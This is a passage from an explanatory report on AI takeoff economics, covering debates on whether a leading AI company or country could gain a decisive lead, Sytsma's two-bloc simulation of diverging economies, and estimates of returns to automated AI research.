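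For example, suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 of them public, and the follower gains 99, made up of the 90 public ideas and 9 of its own. A three-year lead is then 297 ideas. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the lead grows by 10 ideas a year, so after a year it is 307. But the follower now gains 990 ideas a year, so it could gain 307 in less than four months. A decisive lead would still be three years, which at this pace is 2,970 ideas.

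The outcome depends on how much of the research the leader does itself. The table compares this case with one in which the leader finds 30 ideas a year, the follower finds 10, and both get another 70 from public sources. In both cases, the leader starts three years ahead, the pace of research jumps at the start and then stays constant, and a lead is decisive when it equals 30 years of research at the old pace.

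| Share of its new ideas that the leader finds itself | Initial lead | Decisive lead | Time needed at 10 times the old pace | Time needed at 100 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 297 ideas | 2,970 ideas | 267 years | 27 years |
| 30% | 240 ideas | 2,400 ideas | 11 years | 13 months |

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still believed that a short lead could be decisive and that such leads were common. He also thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the example, this is true if progress is 100 times as fast, but if it is ten times as fast, the takeoff would have to last 11 years. The follower must also be weak,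 because the gap in ideas would not grow if the second company also found 30 ideas a year.

Research feedback could raise the leader's share, because public discoveries matter less to a company whose own AI systems do most of its research. Secrecy among its rivals would also help the leader. The fewer ideas anyone publishes, the closer the contest comes to one with no shared ideas, in which the follower never gains on the leader.

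A commenter on Kokotajlo's review argued that spying may speed up much less than technology does, because it depends on people and institutions. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive lead more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. Rivals would also need time to understand what they stole. Thirty years was plenty of time to master a stolen industrial process, but four months might be too short to learn to use a leader's source code as well as the leader, though AI could help the thieves learn faster.

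### Why the projects have not already merged

Kokotajlo also asked whether a project with more computing power than its rivals might pull ahead without any secret ideas. Christiano thought this depended on whom it was compared with. In a world where AI is about to transform everything, computers account for a large share of all spending, so a project with more of them than everyone else combined would already be a large part of the world economy. He said this would be a "coalition of states" rather than a project.

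A project could instead have more computing power than any single rival but only a small fraction of the world's total. Christiano argued that it could win from that position only if economies of scale were decisive and nobody had yet exploited them. That would be an enormous market failure, which he thought was possible but needed an explanation.

Suppose that a firm's research output equals its budget raised to the power 1.3. Ten firms with a budget of 1 each produce 1 unit each, or 10 in all. If they merge, their combined budget of 10 produces 10 to the power 1.3, or about 20 units, which is twice as much research for the same money. Investors also have reason to favour large firms, since an extra dollar produces about twice as much research in a firm with a budget of 10 as in one with a budget of 1. If the exponent is 0.9 instead, the merged firm produces only about 8 units, so the ten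 firms produce more if they stay separate. So if ten similar firms go on competing, either the exponent is probably not much above 1, or something is preventing them from merging.

An antitrust authority may block the merger because a single seller could raise prices, even if the merged firm would do twice as much research. Distrust among the founders is another obstacle. They would have to agree on who controlled the merged project, and the more powerful they expected it to become, the more each would fear being shut out. Investors may also not recognise the returns to scale until late.

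Pooling research across national borders is harder. An American and a Chinese company would need permission from both governments, and no court has authority over both governments if one later breaks the agreement. Within its own borders, a government can suspend antitrust law, order companies to share their chips and staff, or fund a single project from taxes. If there are large unexploited returns to scale, governments are therefore better placed than companies to exploit them. The resulting projects would usually be national or belong to an alliance whose members trusted one another.

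Christiano readily accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. His disagreement with Kokotajlo was therefore mainly about companies. Kokotajlo later replied that a company would not have to fight the US government, because it might gain control of the government through lobbying and activism made more effective by AI.

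The leader's rivals could also join forces against it. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would have trouble keeping its discoveries from the leader, because it would include many more people who might leak or sell them. He also observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could unite to defeat the most powerful one, but usually don't. Christiano expected the coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, in which companies already pay to use one another's private technology, so he thought the rivals could share their advances through trade, without a treaty.

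Competition may also use up exceptional profits before anyone earns them. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, pointed out that nobody owns the right to try most new projects. If being first brings a large reward, competitors start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, although the project would pay much better if everyone waited. Microsoft's control of the PC operating system market gave it many attractive investments, but its competitors had foreseen such rewards and had competed harder to win that market in the first place. If a prize is worth $100 billion and five companies have equal chances of winning it, each can justify spending up to $20 billion, so together they may spend the whole value of the prize.

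Hanson was arguing about average returns and economic growth, and his example shows that a race can still have a single winner. His argument is still a reason to think that one AI project is less likely to find a huge opportunity its rivals have neglected. If investors expect AGI to be worth a great deal, they will fund several attempts early. The argument is weaker if only a few companies can raise enough money to compete, or if investors underestimate how much AGI will be worth.

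### How technology spreads between countries

A government that prevents leaks from its AI laboratories still has to stop other countries from copying the products that AI makes possible. Buyers can take apart a chip, phone or robot to learn how it works. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

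*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives a further reason to expect technology to spread. If the United States led in AGI, it would have an enormous supply of cognitive labour. To make the best use of it, American companies would need manual workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in German factories how to build new kinds of robots. Those robots, and the ones they go on to build, would then be in Germany.

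A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the profits, but if several companies competed, most of the profits might go to the German factory owners. In both cases the production would take place in Germany, where the government could tax it.

An AI company would not always want to prevent copying. In his discussion with Kokotajlo, Davidson imagined an American AI company that sells its services to other American firms, which use them to invent new products. The AI company could earn more by selling the same services to German firms that want to copy those products. It would have a strong reason to refuse only if it had invented the products itself, so the US government would have to step in to protect the other American firms.

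The coordinated effort Davidson thought necessary would therefore have to limit foreign sales. American AI companies would lose much of their revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Many Americans would also object to shutting out other democracies so that their own country could dominate them. He thought the United States and its allies were more likely to act together against authoritarian countries, building on their existing controls on AI chip exports. A small group that seized power in the United States might also make such an effort, using obedient AI systems to run the government and block trade.

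Davidson was more uncertain about this than about any other part of his argument. American companies might gradually buy up factories abroad, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy new technology. In the discussion, he also conceded that if AI software progressed very rapidly, a country six months behind might have AI too weak to reverse-engineer the leader's products in time. Once software progress levelled off, the follower would have almost equally good AI and could catch up if industrial growth still had many years to run.

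Governments might also agree to share information. Kokotajlo, who in 2019 described how a project might benefit from secrecy, has since helped write *AI 2040*, a set of proposals for delaying superintelligence. Under the plan, the United States and China would be extremely open about their AI research to prevent a race, according to a podcast introduction from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

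### Whether one company could outgrow the world

Davidson thought the spread of technology would be less of a problem for a company than for a country trying to outgrow the world, because a company is usually better coordinated and can refuse any trade that would help its rivals catch up. He still considered a company less likely to succeed, because it would have to obtain most of the world's physical capital.

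*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* describes a scenario in which one company automates AI research first and gains a temporary lead. The company makes the lead last by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. It then controls nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, counting both quantity and quality, but still needs factories and robots to turn that labour into output. It has to acquire them before another company catches up.

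The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so the company cannot buy more than everyone else owns. Davidson generously supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months to expand it. If the capital can build copies of itself and doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the capital doubles every two months, the company has only about $23 trillion after nine months. If it doubles once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company has about $1.7 trillion by then and would need more than eight years to overtake the rest of the world. He therefore thought capital probably would not grow fast enough immediately after AGI. He also expected the government to have strong reasons to intervene, since the company's factories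 could make weapons.

He later added a note to the post saying that the calculation should start from the more capable AI that would exist after AI systems had rapidly improved their own software. Such AI might design robots and factories that multiply much faster, so he now found it more plausible that a company could outgrow the world. This revision does not make the government any less likely to step in.

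Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much ASML could gain by threatening to wait and sell to a follower. Kokotajlo thought that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, hack it, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson replied that firms like ASML keep important knowledge offline or in their employees' heads, and that replacing equipment they had accumulated over many years would take many months. But he conceded what he called Kokotajlo's strongest argument, that if the leader could sabotage every rival project for years, ASML would have no other buyer to wait for.

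## A simulation of two competing blocs

A leader pulls away if feedback enlarges its lead faster than copying shrinks it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, February 2026), Sytsma models both forces in a world with AGI and two blocs, a leader and a follower. He solved the model's equations 4,000 times with different numbers to see when an early lead fades and when it grows.

### The gaps between the blocs

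Sytsma models only the gaps between the blocs, not how rich or advanced either one is:

- The technology gap (Δx) is the leader's advantage in how much each unit of labour, human or artificial, can produce.
- The deployment gap (Δz) is its advantage in how much AI labour it has put to work.
- The hardware gap (Δh) is its advantage in chips, data centres and power.
- The capital gap (Δκ) is its advantage in all other machines and buildings per worker.

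Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a leader with three times the follower's income would end up with nine times.

Three equations give the change in the gaps per year:

Change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

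Change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They widen the gaps for the first months and then fade. The other Greek letters are constants, and Δy is the income gap.

In the technology equation, λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If λx is negative, the follower catches up by copying. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λx represents research feedback. β measures learning from use. A bloc can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so β multiplies the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps.

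In the deployment equation, ρ measures how strongly better technology leads to wider use, and λz, which is always negative, measures how fast the follower catches up in use. The τ term holds deployment back when it gets ahead of hardware. In the hardware equation, μ measures how strongly a richer bloc invests in chips and data centres, and λh, also always negative, measures how fast the follower builds its own.

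The capital gap makes up 30 percent of the income gap, and technology and deployment make up the rest. Sytsma considered two extremes. With fast capital, investors immediately supply all the machines the more productive bloc can use, and the income gap equals Δx + Δz. With slow capital, each bloc has to save up for its machines, so income takes years to reflect better technology. Slow capital delays divergence but cannot prevent it as long as hardware is plentiful.

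### An unstable regime

Under Sytsma's definition, a leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening the gap and no feasible policy lets the follower restore the balance in time. He formalizes this as instability, meaning that some combination of the gaps keeps growing after the head start has faded. The definition does not depend on the size of the lead. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage if the gap causes itself to widen, even if it is only 5 percent ahead, but not if the gap is shrinking, even if it has ten times its rival's income.

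The verbal definition is stricter than the mathematical one. Instability means the gap widens if nobody changes the constants, but the follower might be able to change them. Sytsma found policies that often worked, and he concludes that regimes can shift and rivals can contest a leader's advantage. He also distinguishes the concept from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. A decisive economic advantage gives the leader far more resources, but not necessarily the ability to coerce anyone with them.

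### How the gap can widen

Research feedback is the simplest cause of divergence. Any positive λx makes the system unstable, because the technology gap then adds to its own growth and no other term in its equation counteracts this once the leader is ahead. On its own, the technology gap would double in about seven years with λx at 0.1 and in less than a year and a half with λx at 0.5.

A lead can also widen when λx and λz are both negative, through the development flywheel. Suppose that hardware is plentiful. A deployment gap of 1 adds β a year to the technology gap, while copying removes |λx| times the technology gap. These balance when the technology gap is β/|λx|. By the same reasoning, a technology gap of 1 can support a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies the deployment gap by:

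(β/|λx|) × (ρ/|λz|)

The gap keeps growing if this product is above 1, which is the same as saying that βρ is greater than λx·λz.

If λx and λz are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, either gap would halve in about three and a half years without the loop. But one trip round the loop multiplies the gap by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. If both gaps start at 0.1, each loses 0.02 a year to catch-up and gains 0.09 from the other. The net gain of 0.07 is 70 percent of the gap, so both gaps double about once a year. With fast capital, a leader that started with 10 percent more income than the follower would have 21 percent more after a year, about twice as much after three years and about 100 times as much after five and a half.

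In practice the leader would soon run short of hardware, because in this example its hardware lead grows more slowly than its use of AI. Its progress then depends on how much of its extra income it spends on chips and data centres. More hardware lets it run more AI and learn more, which raises its income again. With fast capital, this loop makes the gap widen if:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

When λx is negative, both factors on the right are negative or zero in Sytsma's simulations, so the right side is positive or zero. Stronger reinvestment (a higher μ) raises the left side and lowers the right. Sytsma calls the result a hardware moat because the shortage that slows the leader also keeps out a follower with less money.

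The table compares three of his illustrative cases in which technology does not reinforce itself. He chose the constants, and the doubling and halving times follow from his equations with fast capital.

| Case | λx, λz and λh | β | ρ | μ | If hardware is plentiful, the gap | If hardware is scarce, the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | halves in 4 years | halves in 3 years |
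| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | doubles in 5 years | halves in 32 years |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | doubles in 1 year | doubles in 4.5 years |

In the stable-gap case, a hardware shortage is enough to stop the leader from pulling away, although the follower would hardly notice the improvement within a generation. In the flywheel case, the shortage only slows the leader down.

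### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these constants for AGI, so Sytsma gave each a wide range. He based λz on the spread of smartphones and λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3 percent of output on AI infrastructure, roughly the current level, and 10 percent, which he compares to a wartime mobilisation. He found no precedent for β and ρ, so he let them take any value from 0 to 1.

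Each run drew the value of every constant independently from its range, with all values in the range equally likely. The head start was 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and capital was either fast or slow, which made eight combinations of 500 runs each. A 24-month head start alone could make the leader up to about seven times as advanced as the follower in each of technology, deployment and hardware.

In every combination, 20 to 24 percent of the runs converged, meaning that the lead would eventually fade. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

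| Length of head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to go from equality to a 100-fold gap in 20 years. Sytsma chose 100 as a convenient marker, and lowering it to 50 changed the share by only about one percentage point. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold by year 20, when the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. So many leads that count as unstable would look unremarkable for decades.

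A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but did not affect how many runs converged. This follows from the equations, in which the constants alone determine whether a gap grows or shrinks. The head start only determines how large the gap is when the feedback takes over.

Technology reinforced itself in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap (1,942 of 2,024). Of the remaining 82 runs, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and two on the development flywheel alone. The flywheel alone rarely produces such a gap because leaders that start with it usually run short of hardware, but Sytsma thinks it could start a divergence that reinvestment then sustains. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's summary of the report. A few leaders reached that gap in three years.

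### How much depends on the range of λx

Sytsma drew λx from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up 0.50 of the 0.80 range, so about 62 percent of the runs assumed self-reinforcing technology and were bound to diverge. The simulations cannot show that AI research is self-reinforcing, because Sytsma's choice of range determined how many runs assumed it.

They are more informative about what happens if technology does reinforce itself. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these, or 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative λx, only 82 did, or about 5 percent. From these figures, someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that technology reinforces itself could expect a 100-fold gap in about 13 percent of cases. At a 90 percent chance, it would be about 70 percent. Sytsma writes that decisive dynamics "do not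 require exceptional assumptions", and cites the 40 to 60 percent of runs that reached the 100-fold gap. But most of those runs assumed strong research feedback, which is what people disagree about.

In his robustness checks, changing capital's share of income, widening the range of depreciation rates and moving the 100-fold threshold all made little difference, but he reports no run with a narrower range for λx.

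The lower limit of −0.30 comes from studies of how quickly research results become obsolete, usually about 15 percent a year. For the upper limit, Sytsma used a forecast that automation would speed up AI software research three- to sixfold. Software already improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, so its effectiveness doubles every six months. A fourfold speed-up would add three times the current rate, or 4.2 a year. He assumed that half of this gain would matter to the wider economy and that the follower would fail to copy a quarter of that half. This gives about 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.50. He cites evidence for the first assumption but not for the second. If the follower failed to copy only a tenth of that half, the limit would be about 0.2.

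The units also don't match. The calculation gives the speed at which the technology gap would widen, whereas λx is that speed divided by the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A fixed speed-up belongs in the equation as φ, the term for a head start, which would make the gap grow by the same amount each year. For λx to be 0.50, the leader's research would have to keep getting faster as its lead grew. The difference matters less if the leader has automated researchers to itself for a long time, because at 0.53 a year the technology gap would still become 100-fold in about nine years. But the gap would stop widening as soon as the follower automated its own research.

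### Interventions by the follower

Sytsma then asked whether a follower could prevent a 100-fold gap if it acted once the leader had five times its income. He tested two policies. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows its research and its investment in hardware. Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms. In the model, each policy changes several constants when the gap reaches fivefold and keeps them changed until year 20.

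The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented.

| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. The figures in the last column come from only about 80 runs.

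Sytsma attributes the difference to where each policy acts. Most of the changes affect deployment and hardware, so they have little effect on a leader whose research speeds itself up. But the result also depends on how strong he made the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a λx of 0.30 would fall to 0.24 and the gap would keep widening. A policy that lowered λx by 0.30 would stop far more of these divergences, though Sytsma does not estimate how much any real measure would lower it.

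He concludes that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps when it began early enough, and 11.5 percent when it began at a fivefold gap. But without such technology, strength made a large difference. Strong denial that began at a fivefold gap worked three times as often as weak denial, and it worked about as well when it began at somewhat larger gaps.

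The model also leaves out the best reason for acting early, which is that a follower that waited would have less money, fewer allies and less influence over suppliers. Its equations are proportional, so doubling every gap doubles every yearly change. A policy that makes the system stable will therefore eventually close a gap of any size. In the simulations, acting early helps mainly because it can postpone the 100-fold gap beyond year 20.

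It is unclear how a follower could carry out full-stack denial, which would mean cutting off the supply of chips and equipment to a rival with five times its income. It might manage this if it controlled a supplier that the leader could not replace. The US controls on chip exports to China are the best-known measures of this kind, but in that case the country ahead in AI is restricting the one behind.

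### Constant rates and catch-up

All the constants stay the same for 20 years unless the follower intervenes. In the worked example with plentiful hardware, the leader's income would be more than 10^40 times the follower's after ten years, which is impossible in a real economy. Sytsma acknowledges in an appendix that his equations are an approximation around a reference point, and that learning from use could become stronger or new bottlenecks could appear. If improvements in technology ran out, the follower would have time to catch up, as it would in Davidson's growth argument.

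The follower might also copy faster as it falls further behind, because it has more to gain. Sytsma notes that fewer leads would then be unstable, and that those would level off at a "very large, but finite" gap. The size of that gap depends on how quickly copying speeds up as the gap widens. Suppose that only technology matters and that λx is 0.1 while the gap is very small. If λx falls by 0.02 for each unit of gap, the gap stops at 5, where the leader's technology is about 150 times as good. If it falls by 0.1 per unit, the gap stops at 1, where the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. The simulations leave out this effect, which could turn many of the extreme results into moderate ones.

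*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) modelled a leader whose speed does not depend on how far ahead it is. Each month the leader gains v points of capability, while the follower gains a points from its own research and closes a fixed share d of the gap through diffusion. The gap settles at (v − a)/d. For example, if the leader gains 3 points a month, the follower's own research adds 1, and diffusion closes 10 percent of the gap, the gap settles at 20 points, where diffusion gives the follower the other 2 points it needs to keep pace.

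Sytsma's technology equation gives the same kind of result if λx is negative and the leader gains nothing extra from wider use. The two models therefore differ mainly over whether a larger lead makes the leader faster. In Gan's fuller model, better AI speeds up research, but each country's speed depends on its own level of capability, so the follower gets the same boost when it reaches that level. In his baseline, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Gan took the six- and 12-month lags from a scenario and calculated the 81 percent from them, so his model is no better evidence than Sytsma's about how fast AI technology spreads.

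*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a later RAND framework, adds a reason to expect catch-up. Once a developer has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it at falling cost as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. This would help a follower reach the leader's present level, but the leader may have advanced further by then.

### AI as a perfect substitute for people

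The simulations assume that AI can replace human labour in every task, so each unit of AI labour adds to output no matter how much of it a bloc already has. This assumption would fail if production had the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe, because the tasks that only people can do would limit what further AI could add.

In an appendix to his report, Sytsma relaxes the assumption that AI substitutes perfectly for human labor. When people still do much of the work, a deployment gap has a smaller effect on income, which weakens every loop that passes through deployment. As AI comes to do most of the work, this weakening disappears and the model behaves as before. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution would alter the timing and form of a decisive economic advantage without ruling one out. He gives formulas for this version but no simulation results.

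His conclusion holds only if AI and people remain fairly good substitutes. The appendix covers elasticities of substitution above 1, where AI can raise output without limit even if the amount of human labour stays the same. In the earlier weak-link example, the elasticity is one half, and an infinite amount of one task only doubled output. With an elasticity below 1, the same formula gives the opposite result from the appendix, so the more AI a bloc already has, the less a further increase adds to its income. Deployment would then drive divergence only until human tasks became the bottleneck. AGI would leave no such tasks, so this is mainly an objection to applying the model's results to the years before AGI.

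### Trade, theft and force

Sytsma's blocs don't trade, form alliances or fight. He suggests that a follower that bought AI products from the leader would benefit from the leader's progress, but might then have less reason to develop its own. He also says that the model has no third countries and measures income, not military power. Several followers that pooled their research and hardware could be much closer to the leader than any one of them alone, or even ahead of it.

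The follower could also catch up by stealing the leader's AI models. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), current cybersecurity cannot stop states from doing this, and a rival with the skills to use a stolen model could keep catching up. Responding to a similar point about DeepSeek, Sytsma argues that catching up in AI capability does not by itself close the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

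The two views can be compared using his flywheel case, in which hardware is scarce and the gap doubles every four and a half years. If the follower steals everything the leader knows in a single theft, the technology gap falls to zero, but the leader still has more hardware, so it learns faster and moves ahead again. The theft sets the leader back by about three and a half years. Theft can stop the divergence only if the follower keeps its access to the leader's work. Continuous theft would make λx more negative, and with λx low enough the lead would fade.

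*Against racing to AGI* also predicts that states will consider sabotage and military attack to keep a rival from dominating them. The simulations leave out such responses, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income keeps investing and copying as before.

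## Measured returns to AI research

In Sytsma's simulation, most of the extreme gaps arose because better AI made further research faster, but he had to assume how strong this effect would be. The history of AI software offers some evidence. Researchers summarise this evidence with a parameter called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research anyone has done so far) doubles. Software efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.

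Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the easiest improvements come first, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of:

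2^(1/r) / 2

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates even without added hardware. At r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. If the first doubling takes six months, software becomes about 1,000 times as efficient (ten doublings) in three years at r = 1.2, five years at r = 1, and 27 years at r = 0.7.

Even with r below 1, progress can be very fast for a while. In the model from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), the outcome depends on r, on how much automation speeds up research at the start, and on how far software is from its ultimate limits. If r is 0.7 and automation at first makes research ten times as fast, software efficiency first doubles in 18 days instead of six months, and progress takes about 16 months to slow to its old pace. By then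 software is about 200 times as efficient, compared with about six times if progress had stayed at the old pace.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns or, in these terms, that r could be above 1. Their evidence was the rate at which past research had improved AI algorithms. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* does not confirm this independently because, as it acknowledges, both papers draw heavily on the same estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

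A simpler method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which gives r when software improves at a steady pace. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) started from an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. They assumed that research effort was also tripling each year, because staff numbers at the leading companies had been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. That puts r at about 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

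Researchers do not observe software efficiency directly, so they credit software with whatever improvement in ability the growth in computing power cannot explain. Their results differ widely. The table gives the r implied by each estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected, assuming research effort triples every year. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model.

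| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r | Time for each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 3.3 times |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.15 times |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | the same |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.92 times |
| All stages, later estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.70 times |

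The growth of research effort is also uncertain. If it only doubled each year, the threefold gain would imply an r of about 1.6. The data therefore don't establish whether r is above 1. Returns to research do appear higher in AI software than in the economy as a whole, where the growth models' 25 percent gain from doubling research effort corresponds to an r of about 0.3.

### Whether computing power caps the process

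All these estimates come from years in which computing power was growing quickly. This matters because AI developers run many experiments in which they train models to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. Automated researchers might think of experiments much faster than a fixed stock of chips could run them.

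Researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour accordingly has a weight of one third in research and computing power two thirds, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips raises research effort by only 26 percent (2 to the power 1/3). Even at r = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency would then take 1.4 times as long as the last.

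Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Algorithmic improvements have historically raised the efficiency of both experiments and training runs, according to *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a summary of their paper. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, research effort doubles after all and the factor returns to 0.89. They give the same reply to the worry that training a new model takes months.

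The reply works only if experiments can stay about the same size. If researchers can learn what they need only from experiments nearly as large as their best model, every saving goes into larger experiments and the number of experiments stays the same. An attempt to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power, based on changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI companies could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. They admit that this would be expensive, and propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

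Some algorithms may also be useful only at large scale. The gap between the first two rows of the table is one sign of this. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. But they add that companies may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year, and that with a fixed stock they would look for algorithms that suit small training runs, as university researchers already do.

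AI systems may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If training has two steps that cost 50 each, and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even making that step free would only lower the total to 50. Progress would speed up and then stall, as in Jones and Tonetti's account of weak links.

One experiment measured such diminishing returns directly. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a public contest in which people try to make a small language model train as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1 percent improvement took people roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, an estimate that METR called very uncertain. METR then let six AI models continue from a recent record, with up to $10,000 of computing power each.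 They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This is good evidence that spending more on those systems did not replace human researchers on that task. But contributors had already found the easy improvements, and a better system might find others.

### Scaling laws and economic value

Scaling laws describe how a model's performance changes with the computing power and data used to train it. Performance usually rises by a similar amount each time computing power doubles. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one score, each doubling adds about 4.5 points, based on the slope estimated by Cunningham and colleagues.

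Scale has sharply diminishing returns when measured in index points, because the gain per dollar halves with each additional 4.5 points. If a developer has already spent $100 million on computing power, the next 4.5 points cost another $100 million, the 4.5 after that cost $200 million, and the 4.5 after that cost $400 million.

But customers pay for completed work, not index points. If a job has 100 steps and every step must go right, a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the job in 37 percent of cases, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes it in 90 percent. The second system may be worth far more, because a customer can leave it to work without checking everything. If a gain of 4.5 points more than doubles what customers will pay, revenue grows faster than the computing bill. The company can then buy more than twice as much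 computing power for its next model, so the advantage of scale builds from one model to the next.

The data so far give limited support to the idea of very large returns to scale in AI. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold, and investors have covered most of the cost. The comparison is rough because computing power also gets cheaper, and because users appear to gain much more from AI than they pay for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done much better than the average. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue grew in the first quarter of 2026 at a pace equivalent to 81-fold a year. He thought this unlikely to last because there was not enough computing power to serve the customers.

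### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Because AI does not yet do all the research, whether progress feeds on itself depends on how much a better model helps researchers, as well as on r. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff or computing power. If r is 1, this requires each doubling of software efficiency to double research effort too. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

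Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude models had gained 16 points since Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to 9 percent per point, or 48 percent over 4.5 points. At that rate each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very probably too high, but that the gain per point was rising.

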